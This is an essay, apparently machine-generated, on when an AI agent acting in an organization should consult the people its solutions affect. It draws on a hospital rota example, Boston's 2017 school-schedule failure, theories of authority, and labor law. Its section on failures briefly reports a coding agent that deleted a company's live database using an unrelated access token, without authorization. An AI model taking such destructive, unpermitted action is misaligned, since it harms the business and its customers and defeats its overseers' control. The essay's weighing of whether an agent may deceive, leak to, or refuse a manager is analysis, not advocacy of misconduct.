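# When an AI Agent in an Organization Should Seek Buy-In Before Acting on Its Solution

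## Correct solutions that the people affected have not accepted

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with an organization's tools instead of only answering questions. It may edit a database, order stock, pay an invoice or change who works on which day. Its principals are the people and bodies whose instructions it acts on, typically an employer or a manager. An affected party is anyone whose work or interests the agent's actions change, whether or not that person is also a principal.

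The people a system affects are easy to overlook because many of them never use it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders. In their example, a physician uses a language model to take clinical notes, and the patient, family, insurer and hospital administrators all have something at stake. The researchers know of no formula for deciding whom to put first, but they suggest looking for people with little say in the design and those the system is most likely to harm.

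An agent may have a correct solution and permission to carry it out, but the people affected may not have accepted it. Sometimes the agent should simply act, but at other times it should first tell them, ask them or try to win them over, because the solution depends on their buy-in. Buy-in is people's willingness to go along with a decision and help make it work. But asking takes up people's time and delays the benefit of the solution. An agent is over-asking when it seeks input or approval that isn't worth the time and delay.

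Suppose the manager of a hospital ward with 12 nurses wants less overtime and gives a scheduling agent permission to change the rota. The agent checks contracts, leave requests and minimum staffing levels, and finds a lawful, safe rota that covers every shift with fewer overtime hours. But the new rota takes one nurse off the early shifts she has arranged her childcare around, and splits up two colleagues who have worked nights together for years. The manager is the agent's principal, and the nurses and patients are affected parties. Nothing technical stops the agent from publishing the rota at once.

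### Clarification, authorization, notification, consultation and consent

"Checking with someone" can mean at least five different acts, and an agent that has done one may appear to have done another.

| Act | What it consists of | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A question to a principal about what the principal wants | The agent asks the manager whether "less overtime" means fewer hours in total or a cap for each nurse |
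| Authorization | Permission to act, from someone entitled to give it | The manager agrees that the agent may change next month's rota |
| Notification | Telling affected parties about an action without asking for their views | The nurses receive the new rota and its start date |
| Consultation | Asking affected parties for their views while the decision can still change, without giving them a veto | The nurses see a draft and have until Friday to comment, after which the manager decides |
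| Consent | Agreement without which the action does not go ahead | No nurse moves to permanent nights unless she agrees |

An agent seeks clarification and authorization from its principal, and it can get both without learning anything about the nurses. If the agent asks the manager "Shall I publish this?" and she says yes, it has permission but still doesn't know about the childcare, and the manager may not know either. She can also approve a whole class of changes in advance, which sets the agent's scope of autonomy, the agreed limits within which it may act without asking again.

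Timing separates notification from consultation. A message that announces a finished rota and invites feedback is a notification unless a reply could still change the rota. The distinction between consultation and consent is the most likely to cause bad feeling, because a nurse who objects to a draft and then sees it go ahead may think someone ignored her veto. An agent that consults people therefore has to tell them who will decide. Buy-in is a state of mind that the five acts may or may not produce. Nurses can welcome a rota that nobody discussed with them, or refuse to work one after three meetings about it.

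### Wrong, unauthorized or rejected

An agent's solution can fail because it is wrong, because it is unauthorized, or because the people affected reject it or work around it. For example, an agent might write a new rota to reduce overtime on a hospital ward. The rota would be wrong if it left a night shift without anyone qualified to run the ward's equipment, and unauthorized if it borrowed a nurse from the next ward without her manager's agreement. Even if it had neither problem, the nurses might swap their shifts back in private or complain until the manager restored the old rota, and the overtime would return. Better testing helps against wrong solutions and tighter permissions help against unauthorized ones, but neither does much to make the nurses accept the rota.

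Much of the public worry about agents concerns fixes that are wrong or unauthorized. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file that the company had created only to manage web domains. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings.

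Futurism cautioned that Crane's story relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of its actions, and such explanations are poor evidence of why a model acted. The main facts do not depend on that explanation. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the cloud provider Railway, confirmed the deletion and agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid, but the deletion was not authorized in the sense used here, because no one entitled to permit it had done so. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The agent needed to ask only Crane, who would have said no, and had no need to consult the rental firms.

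### The Boston school schedule

In 2017, the people in charge in Boston approved a plan to change school start times. The city's 125 public schools then started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 a.m., so that one bus could serve several schools in turn. This schedule suited few people's sleep, according to the Boston.com article *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). About 73 percent of secondary students started at or before 8 a.m., which pediatricians consider too early for teenagers, while a third of elementary students did not get out until 4:10 p.m. Starting every school at 8:30 would have required far more buses, and moving even one school could disrupt the routes of others.

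Professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won the district's competition for an algorithm. *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, one of two essays on the case by Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman, describes the district's goals in The Regulatory Review. The district wanted more high school students to start after 8 a.m., fewer elementary students to leave after 4 p.m., accommodation for students with special needs, cheaper busing and a fairer distribution of the good time slots. Administrators told the school committee that these goals had been chosen over others, including minimizing overall change in the system.

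The algorithm did very well by those measures. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 percent to over 94 percent, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 percent. Under the old schedule, the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common one only among white students, 39 percent of whom had it. The new schedule would give it to about 54 percent of students in every major racial and ethnic group, according to Goodman's second essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). She put the potential savings at up to $15 million a year.

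The district did consult the community. It described an outreach effort of 18 months and 17 meetings, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), though Goodman dates the start to late 2016, which makes it closer to a year. The district reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through meetings and other outreach, and the MIT team adjusted its work in response. A survey found that 8 to 8:30 was the most popular start time, but Boston Public Schools noted in its slides that there was "no consensus".

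However, the district mostly asked about values and preferences in the abstract. Goodman found that the consultations had not effectively explained how the shifts would change students' days, and that families had no chance to try out the model. The times for each school came out in December 2017, nine months before they were due to start. In the terms set out above, the district consulted people about what a schedule should achieve but came much closer to notifying them about the schedule itself.

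The school committee approved the plan on December 6. It gave 105 of the 125 schools new times, according to WBUR (2017), a Boston public radio station. At 17 elementary schools the change was two hours or more, according to the office of city council president Michelle Wu, and some children would go from a 9:30 start to 7:15. About 200 opponents came to a committee meeting on December 13, and nearly 9,000 people signed an online petition. Parents objected to the lost sleep and to the cost of childcare after the earlier afternoon dismissals. Wu wanted to limit each school's change to one hour per year and threatened to vote against the school budget.

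Superintendent Tommy Chang first tried to keep the plan and consult families afterward. In a letter to them, he called the policy sound and said the district planned to stick to it, but he also announced ten public meetings and postponed the final times until mid-January. On December 22 he dropped the plan, writing in a letter quoted by GBH (2017) that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* reports that Chang was no longer superintendent six months later. The district kept the MIT team's bus routes, which had caused no comparable revolt and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

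The schedule was authorized, but whether it was right is less certain. It met the district's goals very well, but the loudest complaint was about disruption, and officials had dropped the goal of limiting it. The Henderson, a high school, was to open much earlier, although the district wanted high schools to start later and had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students. WBUR (2017) found parents there who could not see why their times had changed at all. To those families, the schedule looked plainly wrong. An agent faces the same difficulty on the ward. A nurse who refuses a shift may be resisting a good rota, or she may know something the rota should have taken into account, and the agent cannot tell which until it hears her reason.

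### Whom the protesters spoke for

The MIT researchers came to think that a privileged minority had blocked a plan that would have served the majority better. Joi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, at first sided with the protesters and signed an op-ed against the district's handling of the plan, but he changed his mind after meeting the team. They showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, who were nearly all white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 percent. Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* argues that the old schedule had been unfair mostly to lower-income families, and that families who were happy with the new one probably paid less attention.

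But the opposition was wider than the photograph showed. The Boston branch of the NAACP called the move "shameful". Together with other civil rights groups, it argued that parents of color more often hold low-wage jobs with rigid hours, and so would have the most trouble with a school day that ended before 2 p.m. Parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance objected to the process as well. In a statement that the Boston Teachers Union published, they asked for respect for families and complained of a lack of transparency.

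Neither side had counted families' views. A photograph of one crowd and a letter from an advocacy group are both weak evidence of what a city's families think, even if the group has long spoken for the families in question. The two sides were also addressing different questions. The MIT figures describe how fairly the good slots would be distributed once everyone had adjusted, while the NAACP was talking about how hard it would be to adjust. The district had conceded in its own equity statement that change might be especially hard on poorer families, so both sides could be right. Views are easier to count on a ward, where an agent can ask all 12 nurses instead of guessing from the three who complain.

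### Why the plan failed, and what came after

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that help people work through scheduling problems, attributes the failure in Boston to stakeholders feeling excluded. That would fit the voice effect, psychologists' finding that people accept a decision more readily when they have had a chance to state their views to whoever makes it. Ito thought the problem was more a lack of understanding, and that people would have agreed the new schedule was better on the whole if they had known what the algorithm was optimizing. He also suspected that the mere involvement of an algorithm upset people. Goodman allowed that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however anyone explained it, in which case the remedy was a different schedule, with more stability and somewhat less equity. The events in Boston don't show how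 much each of these causes mattered, because families got a drastic change and a poor explanation of it at the same time.

The MIT algorithm produced schedules but was not an agent. Officials chose its goals, and a committee voted on the result. An agent with permission to change a rota needs no vote, and its change can take effect before anyone has had time to organize a petition. Nurses can also resist less visibly than protesting parents, so an agent could miss their resistance altogether. One finding still applies to agents: the schedule depended on cooperation that neither a good score on the principal's goals nor the principal's approval secured.

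Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco, with Zhen Lian of Yale. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they gave up looking for the single best schedule. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the computing time from 30 minutes to tens of seconds, and built a spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick constraints and see the best remaining options. The district settled on new times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey a year later suggested that a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved.

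Factors other than the spreadsheet may help explain why San Francisco families approved the schedule. A new state law required later starts, and the schools were teaching online, so families had no current morning routine for the change to disrupt. Accounts also differ on who took part. UVA Darden describes tools for policymakers, while *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents among those who explored the options, so it is unclear how much families shaped the schedule they later approved.

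## Authority to act and the acceptance of that authority

The Boston school committee had the power to approve new start times, but the superintendent gave them up 16 days after the committee approved them. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, offered an explanation for such failures in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He held that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it as a guide to what to do. In *Authority Revisited*, Newport contrasts this acceptance theory with the formal theory, in which authority comes from an organization's owners, who get it from society through the institution of private property. A ward manager's permission to change the rota is formal authority, but the nurses may still not accept the new rota.

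### The zones of indifference and acceptance

Barnard thought people accept an order when they understand it, believe it fits the organization's purpose, believe it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to carry it out. The nurse who has arranged her childcare around early shifts may understand the new rota and agree that it fits the organization's purpose. But if she can't find anyone to collect her child, she can't work the new shifts, and explaining the rota better won't help.

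People rarely weigh each order against a list of conditions. Barnard imagined ranking all the orders an employee might get by how acceptable she would find them. She would refuse some, hesitate over others, and follow the rest without asking whether the manager had any right to give them. He called this last group the zone of indifference. Its width depends on how far the rewards of the job exceed its burdens, so a nurse who is already thinking of leaving will have a narrow one. Colleagues who benefit from the organization want its orders followed, so they help maintain the zone by putting pressure on anyone who refuses. Moving a shift from Tuesday to Wednesday probably falls inside the zone for most nurses, and a move to permanent nights probably falls outside it. But Tuesday may matter a great deal to one nurse, and her manager may not know that.

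Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist, preferred the term "zone of acceptance". In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he described an employee as accepting authority when she lets someone else's decision guide her without weighing its merits. She need not be indifferent, since a nurse can think a rota foolish and work it anyway. In a 1951 paper, Simon used the idea in a model of the employment contract. The worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose her actions later from an agreed set. She signs if she expects the wage to make up for whichever action the employer will choose.

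An AI agent may upset that bargain without breaking any rule. A manager with a spreadsheet and an hour uses only a small, familiar part of X. A scheduling agent can search far more of it, and may find rotas that every contract allows but that no nurse expected to work when she signed her contract. Checking a rota against the contracts therefore doesn't establish that it falls within the zone of acceptance.

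Feldman (1996), in *Incorporating the contrary*, argues that Barnard was trying to legitimate the dominance of formal organization in society. Even if one doesn't accept that argument, the word "indifference" is a problem. From the office, a manager can't tell a nurse who doesn't mind an order from one who obeys because she can't afford to lose her job, and neither can an agent that checks only for complaints.

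### Interest, approval and habit

People accept decisions for different reasons. The sociologist Mark Suchman sorted these reasons into three types in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), a paper about how whole organizations win support. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when nurses support a rota that gives them better weekends, or a rota-writer who takes their requests. Moral legitimacy rests on the judgment that something is right, because its results are good or because someone followed a proper procedure. Cognitive legitimacy rests on taking something for granted. For example, nobody wonders why the ward manager writes the rota every month.

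A new agent has little of this last kind of legitimacy. Handing the rota to software can prompt nurses to ask for the first time who decides their hours, even if the first rota is identical to the one the manager would have written. Better terms or a more open procedure might win the other kinds fairly quickly, but this kind depends on habit, which takes time to form.

Research on the law offers some evidence that such beliefs affect conduct. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday rules, such as those on parking and littering, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities legitimate reported obeying the rules more, even after he allowed for the fear of getting caught. Hamilton, in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, called the book a serious challenge to the view that people obey because it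 is in their interest. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe legitimacy as a sense of obligation together with trust in the authorities, and warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules.

Tyler's respondents reported their own behavior, and a city's police and courts differ greatly from a ward manager. If the finding carries over to work, it should matter most where nobody is checking. The manager can order a nurse to be on the ward at seven. But overtime will fall only if the nurses also do many things that no one can order in detail and that permission from above can't secure, such as swapping shifts sensibly when someone is ill, or mentioning that the rota leaves too few staff on Thursday.

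According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe, nearly two decades after his book, that moral responsibility might guide people in organizations more powerfully than executive authority. The article proposes that "ethical acceptance" describes their willingness to go along better than self-interested indifference does.

### What passes to the agent with its permission

A hospital's board gives a ward manager control over her rota, and she lets the agent change next month's. Her access to the scheduling system passes fully to the agent, so the software will accept its rota as it would hers. Other things that make her rotas work may not pass to the agent.

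One difference between the manager and the agent is her standing among colleagues. Barnard distinguished the authority of position from the authority of leadership, which people grant to someone whose judgment they respect, whatever their post. A manager who has worked nights herself, and once covered Christmas so that someone else could go home, has some authority of leadership. The agent has none on its first day. It might earn some if its rotas work well for six months, though the nurses may credit the manager instead.

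Accountability doesn't pass to the agent either. The hospital can switch an agent off, but that doesn't give a nurse anyone who has to answer her complaint. In New South Wales, according to the law firm Holding Redlich, recent legislation keeps a business responsible for safety risks to its workers even if an algorithm further up the chain allocates the work.

The habit of obeying a role can evidently extend to software, since delivery workers take instructions from an app all day. But in March 2025, the Regional Labour Court in Cologne ruled that app instructions alone did not amount to management authority, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*. A delivery area with no management body of its own therefore could not elect a works council, the body that represents employees in a German workplace. The court did not decide whether workers had to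 follow the app's instructions. However, where software replaces the local manager, workers may also lose the local body that could have objected.

For these reasons, the nurses' zone of acceptance may be narrower for an agent's rota than for the manager's. It could also be wider, for example if they suspect the manager of favoritism. Barnard and Simon had human superiors in mind, so we would also need experiments on how people react to decisions made by AI to settle the question.

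### Whose job it is to win buy-in

On one view, winning over the nurses is the manager's job, and the agent only has to obey her within the limits of its permission and meet any legal duties to the nurses. Many people already think this way about staff who carry out decisions. They don't expect a payroll clerk to hold meetings about an approved pay cut.

The manager can also do things that the agent can't. She can offer the nurse who loses her early shifts the first pick of summer leave, and such inducements widen Barnard's zone. She may know that the hospital is about to merge two wards, and that any talk of shifts this week would start a panic. An agent that canvassed the nurses could make promises she would have to keep, or harden opposition to a plan she meant to introduce slowly. An agent with a duty to win people over also has a reason to become good at persuading them. Staff might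 reasonably prefer a tool that does its task to one that lobbies them, and an employer has reason to worry about software that can gather support for its own plans.

The opposing view is that doing the job competently includes paying attention to the people affected. The manager approved a class of changes and has probably not looked at the 12 individual schedules, while the agent has processed every one. Its data may show that one nurse loses all her early shifts at once, and if the agent ignores this, nobody may notice until the rota is out. The manager also asked for less overtime, and she won't get that from a rota that the nurses work around.

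There is also a moral argument, because the manager can waive her own interests but not the nurses'. We expect a good accountant or engineer to object to an instruction that needlessly harms other people, even when the person giving it is paying them. An agent's speed makes this more pressing. When a manager spent several days on a rota, the nurses heard about it in the corridor and complained before it was final, but an agent can write and publish one in minutes.

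Most of these arguments are compatible. The case for leaving buy-in to the manager implies that the agent shouldn't bargain or campaign by itself. It is hardly a reason to keep quiet when a rota takes away all of one nurse's early shifts, because the manager needs to know that to do her job. The case for attending to the nurses supports finding out how a change affects them and reporting it, but doesn't require the agent to win them over. The two views conflict when the manager has heard about the problem and doesn't care.

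### "Make the change and do not tell the nurses"

Suppose the manager gives the agent exactly this instruction. Her intent is ambiguous. Nurses have to see a rota to work it, so she can't want to hide it for long. She may plan to tell them herself at Monday's meeting, or she may want to publish it so late that nobody has time to object. With a less visible change, such as a new rule for who gets first call on overtime, she could mean that the nurses should never find out.

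The agent has at least six options:

- It can publish the rota and say nothing.
- It can ask the manager what she means, and whether the nurses will hear about the change from her.
- It can warn her about the nurse with childcare and the likely resistance, and then do as she decides.
- It can finish the rota but decline to publish it until the nurses have some notice, and tell her so.
- It can take the matter to someone else with authority over rotas, if the hospital has given it a way to do that.
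- It can tell the nurses anyway.

If getting buy-in is the manager's job, the agent should put its questions and warnings to the manager, then publish the schedule. This works fairly well until a nurse asks the agent whether her shifts are changing. If they are and the agent says "no", it is deceiving her, which goes beyond obeying the manager. It can follow its instructions without lying by telling her to ask the manager, although she may well guess the answer.

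Telling the nurses is a poor choice here, though it may seem to follow from the view that the agent must look after affected parties. The agent may have misread an innocent instruction, and it can't take the news back. No manager could trust such an agent with anything confidential. Under a more careful version of the view, the agent may decline or go to someone more senior, but no more than that.

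So on both views, the agent should first ask the manager about her decision and warn her, which will be enough in many cases. If she confirms that she wants to keep the nurses uninformed so that they can't object, the answer should depend on how much that would harm them. The agent can reasonably go ahead if the change only swaps a Wednesday shift. If a nurse would have two days to find new childcare, openly refusing seems better to me than obeying or secretly telling the nurses, since the manager can still publish the rota herself and take responsibility for it.

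All of this assumes the manager had the right to give the permission. In some countries she doesn't have that right, at least not alone.

### Legal duties to consult

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over when the working day begins and ends and how hours are spread across the week, so the employer needs the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair decides, and its decision takes the place of an agreement, according to the English translation that juris publishes. This is close to requiring the council's consent, except that the committee can approve what the council refuses. If a German ward manager publishes a rota without the council's agreement or a committee decision, the rota is unauthorized in the sense used earlier, because she doesn't hold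 authority over the nurses' hours alone.

The duty applies to individual shifts. In *8 AZB 7/25* (2025), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labor court, upheld a fine of €39,500 against a large municipal hospital operator, or €100 for each of 395 shifts. The operator had sent its works council a department's August 2022 roster on July 27, and the council refused it on August 1. The operator used the roster anyway, without calling a conciliation committee, although a court had ordered it in 2019 to stop doing this. The Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected the argument that the order concerned the roster as a whole, and based its reading on the Act's wording on working hours.

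The operator also argued that it had a duty to protect patients. The judges accepted that a hospital must have rosters, but said it must first do everything it can to avoid imposing shifts unilaterally. The operator had not shown that it submitted this roster early enough. The case did not involve AI, but the reasoning does not depend on who or what drafts the roster. A separate 2016 order against the same operator covers later departures from an agreed roster, so an agent that moved one nurse after publication could breach that order too.

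Compliance is burdensome. The operator told the court that it needed agreement on 695 rosters a month, and that between 75 and 130 a month had gone to conciliation from June 2023 to June 2024. An agent could help by producing drafts earlier, but the operator would still need the council's agreement, however accurately the agent could predict it.

Other German rules apply when an employer introduces the system. Under the Act, an employer must tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures, and must consult it early enough for objections to affect the plans. The council may call in an expert to assess the AI. It also has co-determination over the introduction and use of technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance, which may well include an agent that logs who accepts which shifts. A measure introduced without a required agreement may have no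 legal effect until the agreement is reached, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), and a court could find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. Individual employees can also demand a hearing on matters that concern them from whoever is responsible in the organization, and a conversation with the agent would probably not meet that requirement.

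These rules may change. In July 2026, the German government announced plans to speed up the introduction of software and AI, as Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) describes, but it left the proposals to employers and unions. By December the two sides had agreed on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The plans as Orrick describes them concern monitoring technology, so the rule on working hours would remain. Co-determination exists only where employees have elected a works council, although individual employees have their right to a hearing either way. The Act also exempts church-run hospitals and public authorities, which have separate systems of staff representation.

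The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002), last amended in 2015, sets a lower minimum for all member states. They must require employers to consult employees' representatives before making decisions likely to bring "substantial changes in work organisation" or in employees' contracts. Each country chooses whether this applies to businesses with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. The representatives have a right to meet the employer and get a reasoned response to their opinion. The talks must aim at agreement, but the representatives have no veto. An employer may skip consultation only if, by objective criteria, consulting would seriously harm the business.

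The directive covers a decision based on its size, whether a person or an agent makes it. Moving a whole hospital from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts would surely count, while setting one ward's rota for a month almost certainly would not. An agent makes cases in between harder to judge, since it can reach a new shift pattern through fifty small changes, none of them substantial. The agent also can't meet the duty to consult by messaging each nurse, because the directive defines consultation as a dialogue between the employer and employees' representatives.

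The EU AI Act requires less. Under Article 26(7), employers only have to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. Once a hospital has told its nurses that an agent will write the rotas, the article requires nothing further when the agent writes one. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists task allocation among the high-risk uses, but the Act's wording covers only allocation based on individual behavior or personal traits. An agent that looks only at contracts and leave requests might therefore not count as high-risk, while one that ranks nurses by reliability probably would.

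The duty does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the obligations for this class of high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act leaves other duties to inform or consult workers unchanged, so a German hospital can't use the Act to justify bypassing the works council.

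Under Australian work health and safety law, the duty to consult workers depends on risk rather than technology. The model Act, which every state except Victoria has adopted in some form, requires a business to consult the workers directly affected, as far as is reasonably practicable, when it proposes a change that may affect their health or safety. The business must give them information and a real chance to contribute to the decision, and then tell them the outcome. The Australian Government's *Involve your team early* warns employers that introducing AI can trigger this duty. A single decision can also trigger it. For example, a rota with more back-to-back nights would probably qualify, because tired nurses are a safety risk.

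New South Wales went further in 2026 with a law on digital work systems, which it defines to include algorithms and AI. Businesses will have to consider whether the way such a system allocates work puts workers' health and safety at risk. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* gives excessive workloads and surveillance as examples of the risks. Because the duty applies to the allocation of work itself, it continues after the system is introduced. But it is a duty to assess risk, and the obligation to consult workers still comes from the general consultation rules. In mid-2026 the duty was not yet in force, and SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* gave no start date.

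The Australian rule that best fits the ward is in employment law. The Fair Work Act requires modern awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, to include a clause on changes to regular rosters. Employers must invite employees' views on the effects of a change, including effects on family and caring responsibilities, and consider those views. If such an award covered a nurse and her employer's agent took away her regular early shifts without asking her, the employer would probably be in breach, even if the agent had correctly predicted that she would agree.

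## Why being heard makes people accept a decision, and whether this holds for AI

People care about how a decision gets made, so an agent has a reason to consult the 12 nurses even if it can correctly predict what they will say and would learn nothing new by asking. MacCoun (2005) describes officials in New Jersey who assumed that people in lawsuits cared mainly about money and legal costs. Under the state's arbitration program, however, more suits ended in a hearing. MacCoun argues that this happened because people care deeply about the process itself, even when they lose and even when the process they want is slow or expensive.

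The best-studied example of this is the voice effect, in which having a say makes a decision seem fairer and easier to accept, even to people who lose by it. The effect might help explain why the Boston plan failed. In *Procedural Justice*, a review of the workplace research, Bobocel and Gosse report that psychologists have replicated it repeatedly since the 1970s but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for AI agents because some of the proposed explanations should apply to software as much as to a manager, and others may not.

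### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980, the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules people might use to judge whether a procedure for sharing something out is fair. The rules apply easily to a rota, which shares out good and bad hours.

| Rule | What it requires | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and over time | Every nurse's leave requests count equally, this month and next |
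| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions | The manager doesn't save the best weekends for her friends |
| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | The agent knows about the childcare before it moves the shift |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a wrong decision | A nurse can get a mistaken shift changed after publication |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of every group and individual affected | Night staff and part-timers have a say too |
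| Ethicality | Compatibility with the moral values of the person judging | The agent doesn't search private messages to find out who would put up with nights |

Most researchers treat voice as part of representativeness. Leventhal's criteria were largely speculative, but later studies suggest that people do use similar ones. When Jerald Greenberg asked managers in 1986 about fair and unfair appraisals they had received, they mentioned consistent standards and the chance to appeal. They also mentioned two-way communication, which was not on Leventhal's list.

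A scheduling agent can follow some of the rules well. It can treat 12 nurses consistently, without getting tired or having favorites, and it can be accurate about anything in the hospital's records. The childcare isn't in those records, so the agent can't be accurate about it until someone gives the nurse a chance to speak.

The rules mostly concern how a procedure is set up. In 1986, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people also judge how the decision-maker treats them: whether she is truthful and respectful, asks proper questions and justifies what she does. In one experiment by Bies and Debra Shapiro, business students read about a manager's questionable conduct and thought him fairer if they also read an excuse for it. Some of the benefit of consulting people may therefore come from the explanation and courtesy that usually go with it. An agent can write every nurse a polite explanation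 of her shifts in seconds, but she may not see a message that took so little effort as a sign of respect.

### Control over the outcome, or standing in the group

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker were the first to study fair procedure systematically, using simulated legal disputes. They distinguished process control, the chance to present one's evidence, from outcome control, a say in the verdict. Disputants preferred procedures that gave them process control, and thought those procedures fairer, even when someone else fully controlled the verdict. Thibaut and Walker believed that people want to present evidence because it gives them some indirect control over the outcome. On this view, a nurse tells her manager about her childcare because she hopes to keep her early shifts.

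Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another motive in 1988. According to their group-value model, people learn from their group's procedures where they stand in it, and this affects their sense of self-worth. Asking a nurse for her views shows her that the hospital values them. In earlier research by Tyler and Robert Folger, people were more satisfied with an encounter with the police if the officers had taken them seriously, whether or not they got a citation. Lind and Tyler thought both motives probably operate together. They also expected fair procedures to matter most for long-term loyalty to a group, and outcomes to matter most for satisfaction with a single decision. If so, good consultation on the March rota may make a nurse more willing to accept April's, even if she dislikes March's.

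The two explanations have different implications for an agent. If nurses want control, they should care much more about whether their comments can change the rota than about who collects them. An agent might even do better than a busy manager, since it can try a hundred variations to accommodate one request. But if nurses want recognition, a question from software may mean little to them, because an agent can ask thousands of nurses with no effort, while a manager has to give up time to listen. The effect of asking would then depend largely on whether the nurses see the question as coming from the agent or from the hospital.

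In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value voice only as a way to get a better outcome. If so, they should see no point in speaking after the decision. The researchers gave 179 students a task with a performance goal. Some students could state their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterward, and the rest had no say. Students felt most in control with early voice, less with late voice and least with none. Their fairness ratings followed the same order, so even late voice seemed fairer than none. Perceived control explained some of the effect on fairness but not all of it.

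The gap between early and late voice is hard to interpret, because only the students who spoke before the goal was set got an easier one than first proposed. They may have been responding to the concession as much as to the chance to speak. The comparison between late voice and no voice doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that people value voice for more than its results. However, students with late voice still felt they had more control than those with none, although the goal was already fixed.

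Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) measured people's hopes directly in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students then had four minutes to argue that their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that participants normally got this chance, but that they themselves would write about their hometowns instead. The students who had argued their case were more confident of winning and rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But their confidence did not explain the fairness ratings, and the two were almost unrelated.

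A second experiment, with 355 participants, added a group who were told nothing about a chance to make their case ("voice"). Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among people given voice, 6.28 in the new group and 6.09 among people explicitly refused it. Feeling valued and respected by the experimenter helped explain why people with voice gave higher ratings than those refused it, but did not explain the smaller difference between people with voice and the new group. This suggests that being refused voice hurts people more than being offered it flatters them. An agent that stops asking staff about shifts may do more damage on a ward where the manager has always asked than on one where nobody ever asked.

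These results favor Lind and Tyler's explanation, but the prizes were small ($5 in the first experiment and a chance of a $50 gift certificate in the second), and the participants had no lasting relationship with the experimenter. A nurse who has to pick up a child at three has stronger reasons to care about control than they did.

### When voice helps less, or backfires

Folger, who introduced the term "voice" into this research in 1977, also described a frustration effect. People who state their views and still get a bad outcome can end up more resentful than people nobody asked, particularly if the consultation looks like a sham. A bad outcome causes this resentment only if people also have reason to think nobody was listening, since Folger also found that voice could reduce people's sense of injustice without improving their outcome.

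Hildreth and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. Being able to give their views made people more confident of winning, although only half of them could win. If an agent asks 12 nurses which weekends they want off, and only three can have the first weekend in May, more than three may expect to get it. An agent can make this worse by writing very warmly and attentively.

A leader's confidence also affects how people react to being asked for their views. In two laboratory experiments, *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* compared letting people give their views before a decision with letting them do so afterward. Those heard afterward had more negative emotions and a greater wish to withdraw, but only when the leader was highly confident. Perhaps people expect a confident leader to be able to act on what they say, or doubt that she will change her mind. The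 leaders were human, but an AI agent may provoke the same reaction if it describes a finished rota as optimal and then asks for comments.

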